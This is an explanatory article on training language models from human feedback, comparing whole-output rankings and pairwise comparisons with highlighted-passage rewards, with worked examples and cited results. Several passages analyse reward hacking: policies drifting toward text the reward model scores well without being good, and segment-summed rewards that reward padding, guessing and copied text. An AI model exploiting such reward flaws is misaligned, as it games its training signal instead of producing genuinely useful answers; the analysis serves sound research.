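# Training language models on human feedback: highlighted passages versus rankings of whole outputs

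## How human judgements become a reward for a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model so that people judge its answers more favourably. Developers use it when people can recognise a good answer but developers cannot write a rule that defines one. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT, and developers now combine it with several other kinds of training.

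A person can judge a model's answers by highlighting good or bad passages, or by saying which of several complete answers to the same request is best. Before a training algorithm can use either kind of judgement, someone has to turn it into a number and then decide which stretch of text the number applies to.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, starting from a prompt, the text that a user supplies. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token based on the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one using those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a rule of this kind is called a policy, so "the policy" means the language model under training. A reward model is a separate model that developers train on human judgements so that it can score text no person has read.

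### The usual sequence of training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a standard recipe that goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. The first step is supervised fine-tuning. A model trained only on web text tends to continue a question with more text of the same sort, so developers train it on example prompts with good answers (about 10,000 in the early recipe) until it answers questions instead.

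Next, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt, and people judge them. Lambert stresses that the answers should come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models phrase things differently and a reward model works best on text similar to its training data.

Developers then fit the reward model, which is usually the fine-tuned language model with a small added layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and a complete answer. The data are most often comparisons, which developers link to the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer. The training set for InstructGPT's reward model had 33,000 prompts.

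In the last stage, the policy answers a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring text more probable. People do not judge the answers during this stage, so anything the reward model failed to learn from their earlier judgements is missing from the training signal.

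The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that training pushes hard enough will drift towards text that scores well without being good. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's token probabilities away from those of the starting model. With it, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$$

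where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the complete answer, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. It is zero when they agree. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

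This penalty matters for any comparison between kinds of feedback, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$. If an experimenter replaces one reward per answer with four, one per sentence, the total reward may grow, which would weaken the penalty's effect even though $\beta$ is unchanged. Lambert reports that many developers drop the penalty when they train models to reason on problems with automatically checkable answers, where the reward is harder to exploit.

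### One score, many choices

Suppose a user asks for the three most common gases in the Earth's atmosphere, and the model answers:

Nitrogen is the most common gas in dry air, at about 78 percent. Oxygen comes second, at about 21 percent. Carbon dioxide comes third.

The third sentence is false, because argon comes third. The other three are true. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its method with a different answer to the same question, and that answer contains the same mistake.

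The model chose each of the answer's forty or so tokens. In ordinary RLHF the reward model's score arrives at the last token, and every earlier token has a reward of zero (leaving aside the KL penalty, which many implementations apply to each token). If the answer scores 0.3 and a fully correct one would have scored 0.8, the score doesn't show which choices lowered it by 0.5. Arguably, one choice was responsible for most of the difference, because once the third sentence had begun with "Carbon", the rest followed more or less automatically. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens caused a good or bad result.

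The algorithms in common use rely on a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much better a choice of token turned out than the policy's average from that point. They make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind early RLHF, limits how far each update moves the policy. It also trains a value model, typically another copy of the language model, which predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. The advantage comes from the changes in that prediction:

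$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $s_t$ is the text before token $t$, $V$ the value model's prediction, $r_t$ the reward at that token, and $\lambda$ a setting between 0 and 1. (The full formula also discounts later rewards, but RLHF usually switches that off.)

Suppose the value model predicts 0.8 for the gas answer until the word "Carbon" appears and 0.3 from then on, a drop of 0.5 at that token. With $\lambda = 0$, only that token gets an advantage of −0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, every token before it gets −0.5 too. At 0.95, which Lambert gives as a common default, the penalty halves about every 13 or 14 tokens going backwards, so a fair amount of it falls on the true sentence about oxygen and none on the fourth sentence, which comes after "Carbon".

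PPO can assign a final score to particular parts of an answer with some precision, but only if the value model has learned where its predicted score should drop. It learns this from the reward model's scores for whole answers sampled from the policy. If the reward model does not reliably score "carbon dioxide comes third" below "argon comes third", the value model cannot learn to lower its prediction at the error. The value model therefore has to infer the location of an error from many answers, whereas a highlight would mark it directly.

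Group-relative methods do not use a value model. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced one such method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the basic form, every token of an answer gets the same advantage. If four answers score 0.3, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is 0.7. Every token of the flawed answer, which scored 0.3, then gets −0.4 before the division, whether the token is in the false sentence or a true one.

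Comparing the answers gives the method some information about which passages to change. If all four answers have the same length and open with the identical sentence about nitrogen, the pushes on that sentence are −0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. These add up to zero, so its probability doesn't change. But a true sentence that happens to occur only in the flawed answer, such as the one about 99 percent, becomes less probable. Over many samples such accidents should average out, which is one reason to draw a lot of them. Lambert notes that developers often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than PPO. Lambert also notes a variant for rewards on separate steps of reasoning, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards from the steps that follow.

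### Training on preferences directly

Some of the evidence on finer feedback comes from training without reinforcement learning at all. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same KL-penalized objective but trains the policy on pairs of answers, with no separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra that Lambert sets out in full. For any reward $r$, the policy that best satisfies the objective is

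$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

so an answer's probability under the starting model grows or shrinks according to its reward. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, and it cancels when one subtracts their scores. What remains is a formula for the probability of a human preference that contains only the probabilities of the policy and the starting model. Training on it widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, measured against the starting model.

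DPO is simpler than PPO and takes less compute. It normally trains on a fixed set of pairs, while PPO trains on answers that the policy generates during training. DPO also has no value model. A gain from adding local feedback to DPO therefore may not carry over to PPO, whose value model could already recover part of the same information.

### What a judgement can record

People can give feedback on units of very different sizes. The table lists the forms of feedback from finest to coarsest and shows what each could record about the gas answer.

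| Form of feedback | What the person supplies | The gas answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token | A verdict on one word or part of a word | "Carbon" is bad |
| Passage | A marked stretch of any length, with or without a reason | "Carbon dioxide comes third" is false |
| Sentence | A verdict on each sentence | The third is bad, the others good |
| Step | A verdict on one step of written reasoning | Nothing, as the answer contains no reasoning |
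| Whole answer | A score, say from 1 to 5 | 2 |
| Pair | The better of two answers | Worse than an answer that names argon |
| Ranking | An order of three or more answers | Below the answer that names argon, above one that puts oxygen first |

The order is a little misleading, because the rows for whole answers and pairs both use the whole answer as the unit. They differ in whether the judgement is absolute or relative. It helps to consider that separately from which part of the text is being judged and for which quality.

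The annotators who worked for Wu and colleagues marked the span of text that held each error, from its first token to its last, and gave it a category. Some faults can't be located this way. If an answer leaves out something important, there is no passage to mark, so the researchers let annotators apply the category of incomplete information only to the answer as a whole.

The quality that people judge is independent of where in the text the judgement applies. Wu and colleagues used three categories: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; incorrect or unverifiable facts; and missing information. But people can also highlight a passage without giving a reason, and they can compare whole answers on a single quality, such as truthfulness.

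An absolute judgement concerns one answer by itself, while a relative one depends on the alternatives. The sentence "Carbon dioxide comes third" is false regardless of what other answers exist. Lambert points out that the preferred answer in a pair need not be correct. An annotator would probably prefer the gas answer, despite its false sentence, to a reply that puts oxygen first. This distinction is also independent of the others. A score from 1 to 5 is absolute but covers the whole answer, while a choice between two wordings of a single sentence is relative and local. Developers can turn scores into comparisons by pairing a high-scoring answer with a lower one, but they cannot recover the scores from the comparisons, which determine only differences.

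When an experimenter replaces overall preferences with error marks sorted by category, three things change at once. Raters now mark where each error is, assign it a category and judge the output against an absolute standard. Better results would show that the changes together helped, but not which one was responsible.

A highlight on the third sentence of the gas answer, with the reason "false", records where the problem is, what kind of problem it is, and a judgement that doesn't depend on comparison with other answers. It doesn't record how much the error matters or whether the answer is still the best one available. The lack of a highlight on the other sentences means that annotators found no errors there if they were told to mark every error, but it means very little if they marked only what struck them.

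A comparison records that one answer is better but not why. How much information this loses depends on how the two answers differ. If the only difference is that one names argon, the preference locates the error almost as well as a highlight would. If they also differ in length, order and tone, any of these differences could explain the preference, and the reward model has to use many other pairs to separate them.

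## Rewards built from comparisons and rankings of whole outputs

Suppose an annotator prefers the gas answer, which wrongly puts carbon dioxide third, to a reply that correctly puts argon third but wrongly puts oxygen ahead of nitrogen. Training has to turn that choice into scores while allowing for the chance that another annotator would have chosen differently.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a positive strength and assumes that people choose between two answers in proportion to their strengths. An answer with twice the strength of its rival wins two times out of three. Writing the strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, keeps it positive whatever the score is, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B becomes

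$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The odds in favour of A are $e^{r_A-r_B}$, so the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds.

The same formula also follows from a different assumption, which *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) explains for larger sets of answers. Each time a person reads an answer, its appeal is its score plus a random error, and the person picks whichever answer appeals more at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the formula gives the choice probabilities.

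Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This amounts to minimizing the negative logarithm of each choice's probability, summed over the data. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the carbon dioxide answer, which the annotator preferred, a score of 1.2 and the oxygen-first answer 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})\approx 0.69$ and the loss is $-\log 0.69\approx 0.37$. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been about 1.17. The update raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's, each with a weight of one minus the probability given to the actual choice, which here is 0.31. A pair that the reward model already gets right with near certainty therefore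 has almost no effect.

If a pair of outputs has only one judgement, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards widens. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), a paper on image generators, objects that such losses set no finite target for the reward. It adds that rival methods can push a fairly strong sample down because that sample lost a single noisy comparison.

When several annotators judge the same pair, their split determines the best gap between the two answers' scores. If seven out of ten annotators prefer the carbon dioxide answer, the total loss is lowest at a gap of $\log(7/3)\approx 0.85$ and rises if the gap widens. When each pair has only one judgement, the limit on the gap has to come from similar pairs elsewhere in the data.

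The gap therefore measures how consistently people prefer one answer, not how much better it is. If two answers are identical except that one has a typo, nearly everyone will choose the clean one, and the fitted gap will be large even though the improvement is trivial. Some developers ask annotators how strong their preference is. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes using this information either to require a wider gap for a strong preference or to replace the all-or-nothing label with a number between 0 and 1. A label of 0.7 has the same effect on the loss as seven votes out of ten.

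### What score differences leave out

The loss depends only on the difference between the two outputs' scores. Scores of −8.8 and −9.6 fit the annotator's choice exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.4, so comparisons cannot show whether both answers are good or both are bad. If an annotator has to choose between two replies with invented sources, training will still raise the score of the chosen one.

Definite scores need a zero point, which has to be set by convention. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, require the parameters of their reward function to sum to zero. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, shifted all the scores so that demonstrations, the answers written by their labelers, averaged zero. A positive score then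 means roughly "better than the average demonstration". This is only approximate because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so their comparisons don't determine how high one prompt's scores should be relative to another's. The reward model has to infer that from what it has learned about answers in general.

The missing constant does little harm when the score is used to adjust a policy. Group-relative methods cancel any constant shared by the answers to a prompt, and PPO's value model can learn to predict it. The constant matters more when developers use the score as a threshold, for example to discard poor answers. They can partly compensate by including an answer of known quality, such as an honest "I don't know", among the candidates. The comparison then shows which answers are worse than admitting ignorance.

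### Fitting a ranking whole or splitting it into pairs

The Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to a ranking by treating it as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of all $K$ answers, then the best of those left, and so on until one remains. If $r_k$ is the score of the answer in place $k$, the probability of the whole ranking is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\cdots\succ y_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_j}}$$

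With two answers there is only one factor, and the formula is the Bradley–Terry model again.

The example can be extended with a third reply that gets all three gases right. If the scores are 2 for the correct answer, 1 for the carbon dioxide answer and 0 for the oxygen-first answer, the correct answer comes first with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0)\approx 0.67$. The carbon dioxide answer then ranks above the oxygen-first answer with probability $e^1/(e^1+e^0)\approx 0.73$. The probability of the full order is the product of these, about 0.49, and the loss is 0.72. Five other orders share the rest of the probability, and the most likely of them, at about 0.22, swaps the top two.

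The alternative is to break the ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to each. In the example, the three pairs have probabilities of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.73, whose product is 0.47. This is slightly below 0.49 because the split treats the pairs as separate judgements, which can contradict each other. With these scores, three independent comparisons would form a circle (such as A over B, B over C, C over A) about 13 percent of the time, which cannot happen in a ranking.

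The two losses change the scores similarly. Fitting the whole ranking at once raises the correct answer's score with a weight of 0.33, raises the carbon dioxide answer's with 0.02, and lowers the oxygen-first answer's with 0.36. Summing over pairs gives 0.39 up, zero, and 0.39 down. The carbon dioxide answer, ranked in the middle, hardly moves under either loss, but its score would have gone up with a weight of 0.27 if it had been compared only with the oxygen-first answer at the same scores.

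Which method is better depends partly on how well the Plackett–Luce model describes how people rank answers. Zhu and colleagues prove that the whole-ranking fit uses data more efficiently when the model is true. But the model implies that adding an answer to the list lowers every other answer's chance of coming first by the same proportion. If the added answer is a copy of the correct one with a comma moved, the carbon dioxide answer's chance of coming first falls from 0.24 to 0.15, although the copy gives nobody a new reason to reject the carbon dioxide answer. This is a realistic concern because answers sampled from one policy are often near copies of each other. Splitting the ranking into pairs requires only the weaker assumption that each pair follows the Bradley–Terry model.

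### How InstructGPT collected rankings

OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. This was meant to save time, since a labeler who has read a prompt once can judge several answers to it. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Those 36 pairs contain less information than 36 separate judgements can, because nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders. A ranking of nine therefore contains at most about 18.5 bits of information, the amount in 18 or 19 independent choices between two equally likely options.

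When Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the overlapping pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning it fitted its training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Their explanation is that each answer appears in $K-1$ pairs and so could contribute to $K-1$ separate updates. With nine answers, one pass uses each answer eight times.

Their solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together as a single item in a training batch. The reward model then scores each answer once, and the loss compares the scores in every combination:

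$$L=-\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right)$$

Processing all the pairs from a nine-answer prompt together takes nine passes through the reward model, compared with 36, by the paper's count, if the pairs are processed separately. It also stopped the overfitting and improved the reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons. As Lambert points out, the fraction in front of the loss keeps prompts with more answers from dominating it. Without that fraction, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four.

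InstructGPT collected rankings but trained its reward models on pairs of outputs. The models correctly predicted about 72 percent of the choices made by labelers who had supplied training data, and about 70 percent of those made by labelers held out from training. The labelers agreed with each other at a similar rate, about 73 percent, so a more elaborate loss may not have had much room to improve the predictions.

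The single score also doesn't show which qualities were given priority. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in the training data but asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. For evaluation, labelers also answered yes-or-no questions about each output, including whether it contained made-up information. The reward model's loss doesn't use such judgments because it depends only on the order of the outputs.

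### Training the policy on lists directly

The algebra behind DPO works for rankings as well as pairs. Researchers replace the reward model's score in the Plackett–Luce formula with a quantity computed from the policy's own probabilities.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, use the average log-probability of an answer's tokens:

$$r_\pi(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

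Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Their method, PRO, first raises the top answer's score relative to all the others, then removes that answer from the list and does the same for the second, continuing down the ranking. A second term trains the policy to imitate the top answer, which keeps the text fluent. Removing this term from training on pairs cut the overlap between the model's answers and reference texts by more than half.

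Song and colleagues used human-labeled pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. To make longer lists, they added answers from other language models and had a reward model rank them, because ranking by hand would have cost too much. They trained every policy from a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and scored the results with a second reward model. On the original pairs, PRO scored 55.4 and DPO 52.8, so some of PRO's advantage does not come from longer lists. When they added a third answer from Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, DPO was slightly ahead, at 59.3 to 58.7, but PRO led by 68.0 to 64.1 when the third answer came from ChatGPT instead.

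These gains came more from the added text than from the ranking. A model trained only to imitate the top answer scored 48.8 on the original data and 63.8 once ChatGPT's answers were added. On lists of three, the order of the answers below the top one added little. When the researchers kept only the first step of the list loss, which ignores that order, the score dropped from 68.0 to 67.8 with ChatGPT's answers and from 58.7 to 58.1 with Alpaca's.

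Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled test of the losses in *LiPO*. They gave every method the same lists of eight answers and scored the answers with the same log ratio as DPO. A reward model trained on human comparisons judged every pair in a list, and each answer's label was its average probability of winning.

The paper's own method, LiPO-λ, uses the pairwise loss but weights the pairs differently. A pair counts for more when its two labels are far apart and when swapping the two answers would change the top of the policy's current ranking. The paper illustrates the need for this with two lists of answers, one labeled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. A loss based only on order treats them identically. If the policy already ranks both lists correctly, LiPO-λ gives the pair of best and worst answers about 50 times as much weight in the first list as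 in the second.

The table gives results for a policy with 770 million parameters. The first two columns show how often a language model judge preferred the policy's output to a reference text, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. The other two show how often human raters chose each method's output as the best of the three.

| Loss | Summaries, model judge | Dialogue, model judge | Summaries, human raters | Dialogue, human raters |
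|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | 67.1% | 44.8% | 19% | 20% |
| Whole ranking (Plackett–Luce) | 67.1% | 43.3% | 16% | 20% |
| Weighted pairs (LiPO-λ) | 68.3% | 47.9% | 40% | 27% |

Fitting the whole ranking at once did no better than splitting it into pairs. The weighted loss, LiPO-λ, did best, but part of its extra information came from the size of the reward model's labels, which a plain human ranking doesn't include. Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on human rankings of three answers from the OpenAssistant dataset. The win rates were 25.5 percent for equally weighted pairs, 23.5 percent for the whole ranking and 27.1 percent for LiPO-λ. The validation set had only 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over equally weighted pairs amounts to two or three prompts.

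In the same paper, most methods improved when the lists had more than two answers. The experiment did not control for the number of judgements, which grows with the square of the list's length.

### Lists against pairs at an equal budget

Someone deciding what to ask annotators needs a comparison that holds labelling effort fixed and changes only the format, but much of the recent work does not make that comparison. Tang and Feng developed losses for cases where a person picks the single best answer or the best few from a set. In the simplest version, the Plackett–Luce product stops after the chosen answers. They report better results than competing methods on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also point out that many academic studies score several answers with a reward model and then keep only the highest and lowest. A list method can beat a baseline trained on those pairs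 because it uses labels the baseline discarded, which would not show that lists are better to collect.

Another 2025 paper, *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, reports an average of 46.2 percent on six benchmarks for a small Llama model, against 43.7 percent for ordinary DPO. The method uses lists and also mixes several dimensions of preference, so the gain may not come from the lists. The benchmarks test abilities such as mathematics and common sense, so the scores are a poor guide to whether people would prefer the answers.

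*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, August 2026) holds the number of labelling queries equal, but its labels do not come from people and it does not involve a language model's answers. The researchers trained simulated robot arms on three tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model (one that takes images and text), ranked camera images by how far the task had progressed. In each round of training it answered four queries, each about a pair of images or a list of three, four or five. The researchers used each list in two ways, fitting it whole and splitting it into pairs. The table shows the average success rate over five runs.

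| Format and loss | Images per query | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pairs | 2 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings split into pairs | 3 | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings split into pairs | 4 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings split into pairs | 5 | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Rankings fitted whole | 3 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings fitted whole | 4 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings fitted whole | 5 | 81% | 54% | 26% |

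No format is consistently best. The clearest difference between the two uses of a list, 26 percent against 7 percent, is on Button Press with five images, and it is no longer statistically significant once the researchers correct for the number of tests they ran (p rises from 0.045 to 0.405). With five runs per condition and standard errors as high as 22 percentage points, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

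The comparison with single pairs is more surprising. Both conditions used the same number of queries, but a ranking of five images implies ten pairs, so the list condition had ten times as many pairs to learn from and still showed no dependable advantage. Perhaps the vision-language model ranked similar images unreliably, or perhaps four pairs per round were already enough for the easiest task. Human annotators take longer to rank five answers than to choose between two, so a fair test on text would give two groups of annotators the same number of hours, one to compare pairs and the other to rank lists, and then train otherwise identical models on the results.

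### The false sentence in the preferred answer

In all of these methods, each judgement still applies to a whole output. If developers use DPO on the first comparison, in which the carbon dioxide answer beat the oxygen-first one, the loss pushes every token of the preferred answer up with the same weight, $\beta(1-\sigma(\text{gap}))$, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The gap is the difference between the two answers' DPO scores, and it is zero at the start of training. If $\beta$ is 0.1, each token in the preferred answer then gets a weight of 0.05, including those in the false statement "Carbon dioxide comes third", and each token in the rejected answer gets −0.05, including those in its true statement about argon.

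The effect may even be larger on the false sentence than on the true ones. Raising a token's log-probability changes the policy most where the policy was uncertain, and very little where it already gave the token a probability near 1. The policy probably gave "Carbon" a lower probability than it gave "Nitrogen" at the start of the answer, so the same weight changes the policy more at the error.

A separate reward model adds a step, but the comparison still rewards the answer as a whole. If the policy's other attempts at the question are worse, the carbon dioxide answer scores above average and becomes more probable, including its false sentence. A ranking helps only if the candidates include the fully correct answer, because the carbon dioxide answer is then in the middle and its probability barely changes.

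Otherwise the correction has to come from many comparisons. Suppose exactly one answer in each pair contains the false sentence, and the answers' other qualities vary independently of the error. If people choose the answer without the error 62 percent of the time (a reward gap of 0.5), it takes about 67 pairs for that preference to be two standard errors above an even split. If the error matters less and the rate is 52.5 percent, it takes about 1,600 pairs. An annotator who notices the error can mark it in one reading.

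A training set is unlikely to contain 67 comparisons about the third most common gas. InstructGPT's training set had one ranking per prompt, so its reward model had to learn from other prompts that false statements lower an answer's score, and then recognise the statement about the gas as false. Averaging also fails if the error tends to come with something people like, such as a longer or more confident answer. In that case, more comparisons only strengthen the learned association between the error and a higher score.

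## Rewards built from highlighted passages

A highlight on the false sentence of the gas answer shows where the error is, but training also requires a number and a choice of which tokens it applies to. Researchers have turned highlights into a training signal in three ways. Some give each marked token its own weight. Others train a classifier to predict where people would highlight new text. Still others have a model rewrite the marked passages and use the old and new versions as a comparison.

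### Weighting the marked tokens

The most direct method needs no reward model. Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018), in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, proposed it for translation at eBay, where a user may not know the source language but can often recognise a well-translated phrase. The user highlights the correct parts of a translation, and the model then trains on its own output with the loss

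$$L=-\sum_{t} w_t\,\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $w_t$ is 1 for a token that the user marked as correct and 0 for every other token. If all the weights were 1, the model would simply learn to repeat itself.

Suppose a reader highlights the true sentences of the gas answer. Training makes those sentences more probable and leaves the false one, "Carbon dioxide comes third", out of the loss. This doesn't directly make the false sentence less probable. It also stays in the context, so the model is also trained to write whatever came after it.

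In *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), ten annotators, mostly translation students, marked the incorrect words in German translations of TED talks rather than the correct ones. Each marked token got a weight of −0.5 and each unmarked token 0.5. The researchers chose a negative weight because a weight of zero removes errors from the gradient, which determines how training changes the model. The penalty gave a small but statistically significant improvement over weights of 0 for marked tokens and 1 for unmarked ones.

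This update has the same form as the one used in reinforcement learning, with a person's mark in place of the estimated advantage. It has two weaknesses. The upward push on a correct token fades as its probability approaches 1, but the downward push on an incorrect token persists as its probability approaches 0, so the loss can fall indefinitely and developers have to limit training in some other way. The penalty also gives no information about the right word. If "Carbon" becomes less probable, the lost probability goes mainly to alternatives the model already favoured, which may not include "Argon".

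Weighting also works only on text that people have highlighted. Once training has changed the policy, people would have to highlight its new answers too.

### Predicting highlights on new text

A classifier removes that limit. Wu and colleagues trained theirs on answers to questions that came with Wikipedia passages. They told workers to mark the shortest possible span for each error, then converted the spans into labels for fixed segments. They labeled factual errors by sentence. They grouped irrelevance, repetition and incoherence into one category (called relevance below) and labeled it by clause, splitting sentences at commas and semicolons.

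A segment gets the label "has error" if any marked span of the relevant category overlaps it. So if a worker marks only the words "Carbon dioxide", the whole third sentence gets the label. The classifier reads the question and the answer, with a separator before each segment, and predicts at each separator whether the next segment contains an error. The factual classifier also reads the Wikipedia passages.

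During reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers and the classifiers check them. A segment earns +1 if the classifier predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one, and the reward goes to the segment's last token. Wu and colleagues combine the categories in one formula:

$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

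Here $k$ is the category, $L_k$ the number of segments for that category, $R_k(x,y,j)$ the score of segment $j$, $w_k$ the category's weight and $T_j^k$ the position of the segment's last token. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. The last term is the KL penalty, which applies to every token. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness, which has its own reward model.

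At the end of "Carbon dioxide comes third", the policy gets a reward of 0.3 because the sentence is relevant and −0.5 because it is false, for a total of −0.2. A true and relevant sentence gets 0.8.

PPO still has to determine which tokens led to the reward, and its value model still has to learn to lower its prediction at "Carbon". This should be easier than with a single score for the whole answer, because the reward comes only a few tokens after the mistake.

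The classifiers also make mistakes. On answers kept out of training, the factual classifier labeled about 78 percent of sentences correctly and the relevance classifier about 70 percent of clauses, so about 30 percent of the relevance rewards would have had the wrong sign. Because each reward is either +1 or −1, a prediction with a probability of 51 percent counts as much as one with a probability of 99 percent.

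### The incentive to write more

The gas answer has four sentences, the last of which gives the combined share of nitrogen and oxygen in the air as about 99 percent. We count each sentence as one clause, leave out completeness and the KL penalty, and assume that the classifiers make no mistakes. Relevance contributes $4\times0.3=1.2$. Three true sentences and one false one contribute $3\times0.5-0.5=1.0$ for factual accuracy, so the total is 2.2. The table compares this total with those for other versions of the answer and includes two other ways of combining the sentences' rewards.

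| Version of the answer | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2 | 0.55 | −0.2 |
| False sentence deleted | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| False sentence corrected | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Another true, relevant sentence added to the original | 3.0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| First sentence alone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When the rewards are summed, correcting the error raises the total more than any other single change. But a policy that doesn't know about argon gains only 0.2 by deleting the false sentence, and 0.8 by keeping it and adding a true one. Adding two true sentences brings the total to 3.8, which is more than the corrected answer gets, even though the error remains.

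The incentive also applies to guesses. If a relevant sentence has probability $p$ of being true, its expected reward is

$$0.3+0.5p-0.5(1-p)=p-0.2$$

so the policy gains by writing any relevant sentence that has more than a 20 percent chance of being true. An irrelevant sentence that is certainly true still earns $-0.3+0.5=0.2$ if it consists of a single clause. Copying true sentences from the source passages is therefore a good strategy unless the relevance penalty is large enough to prevent it. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward altogether, the outputs became about three quarters longer and contained a lot of copied text.

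The choice of zero point causes this. If a good segment earned 0 and a bad one −1, the original answer would score −0.5, and adding a true sentence would leave that unchanged. The policy could then get the maximum of 0 by writing nothing. A constant added to segment rewards counts once per segment, rather than once per answer as it would with whole-answer scores. PPO's value model doesn't cancel this effect, since ending an answer forfeits the rewards that later sentences would have earned. The KL penalty and a length cap restrain the policy, but neither depends on whether the extra text is useful.

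### Sums, averages and minimums

The usual method is to add up the segment rewards, which is how the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the reward for a whole output. Averaging them instead removes most of the incentive to pad, but it can favor answers that are too short. In the table, correcting the false sentence earns no more than deleting it, and an answer that stops after nitrogen gets the same 0.8. Training on the average alone therefore gives a policy no incentive to add a second sentence that might be wrong.

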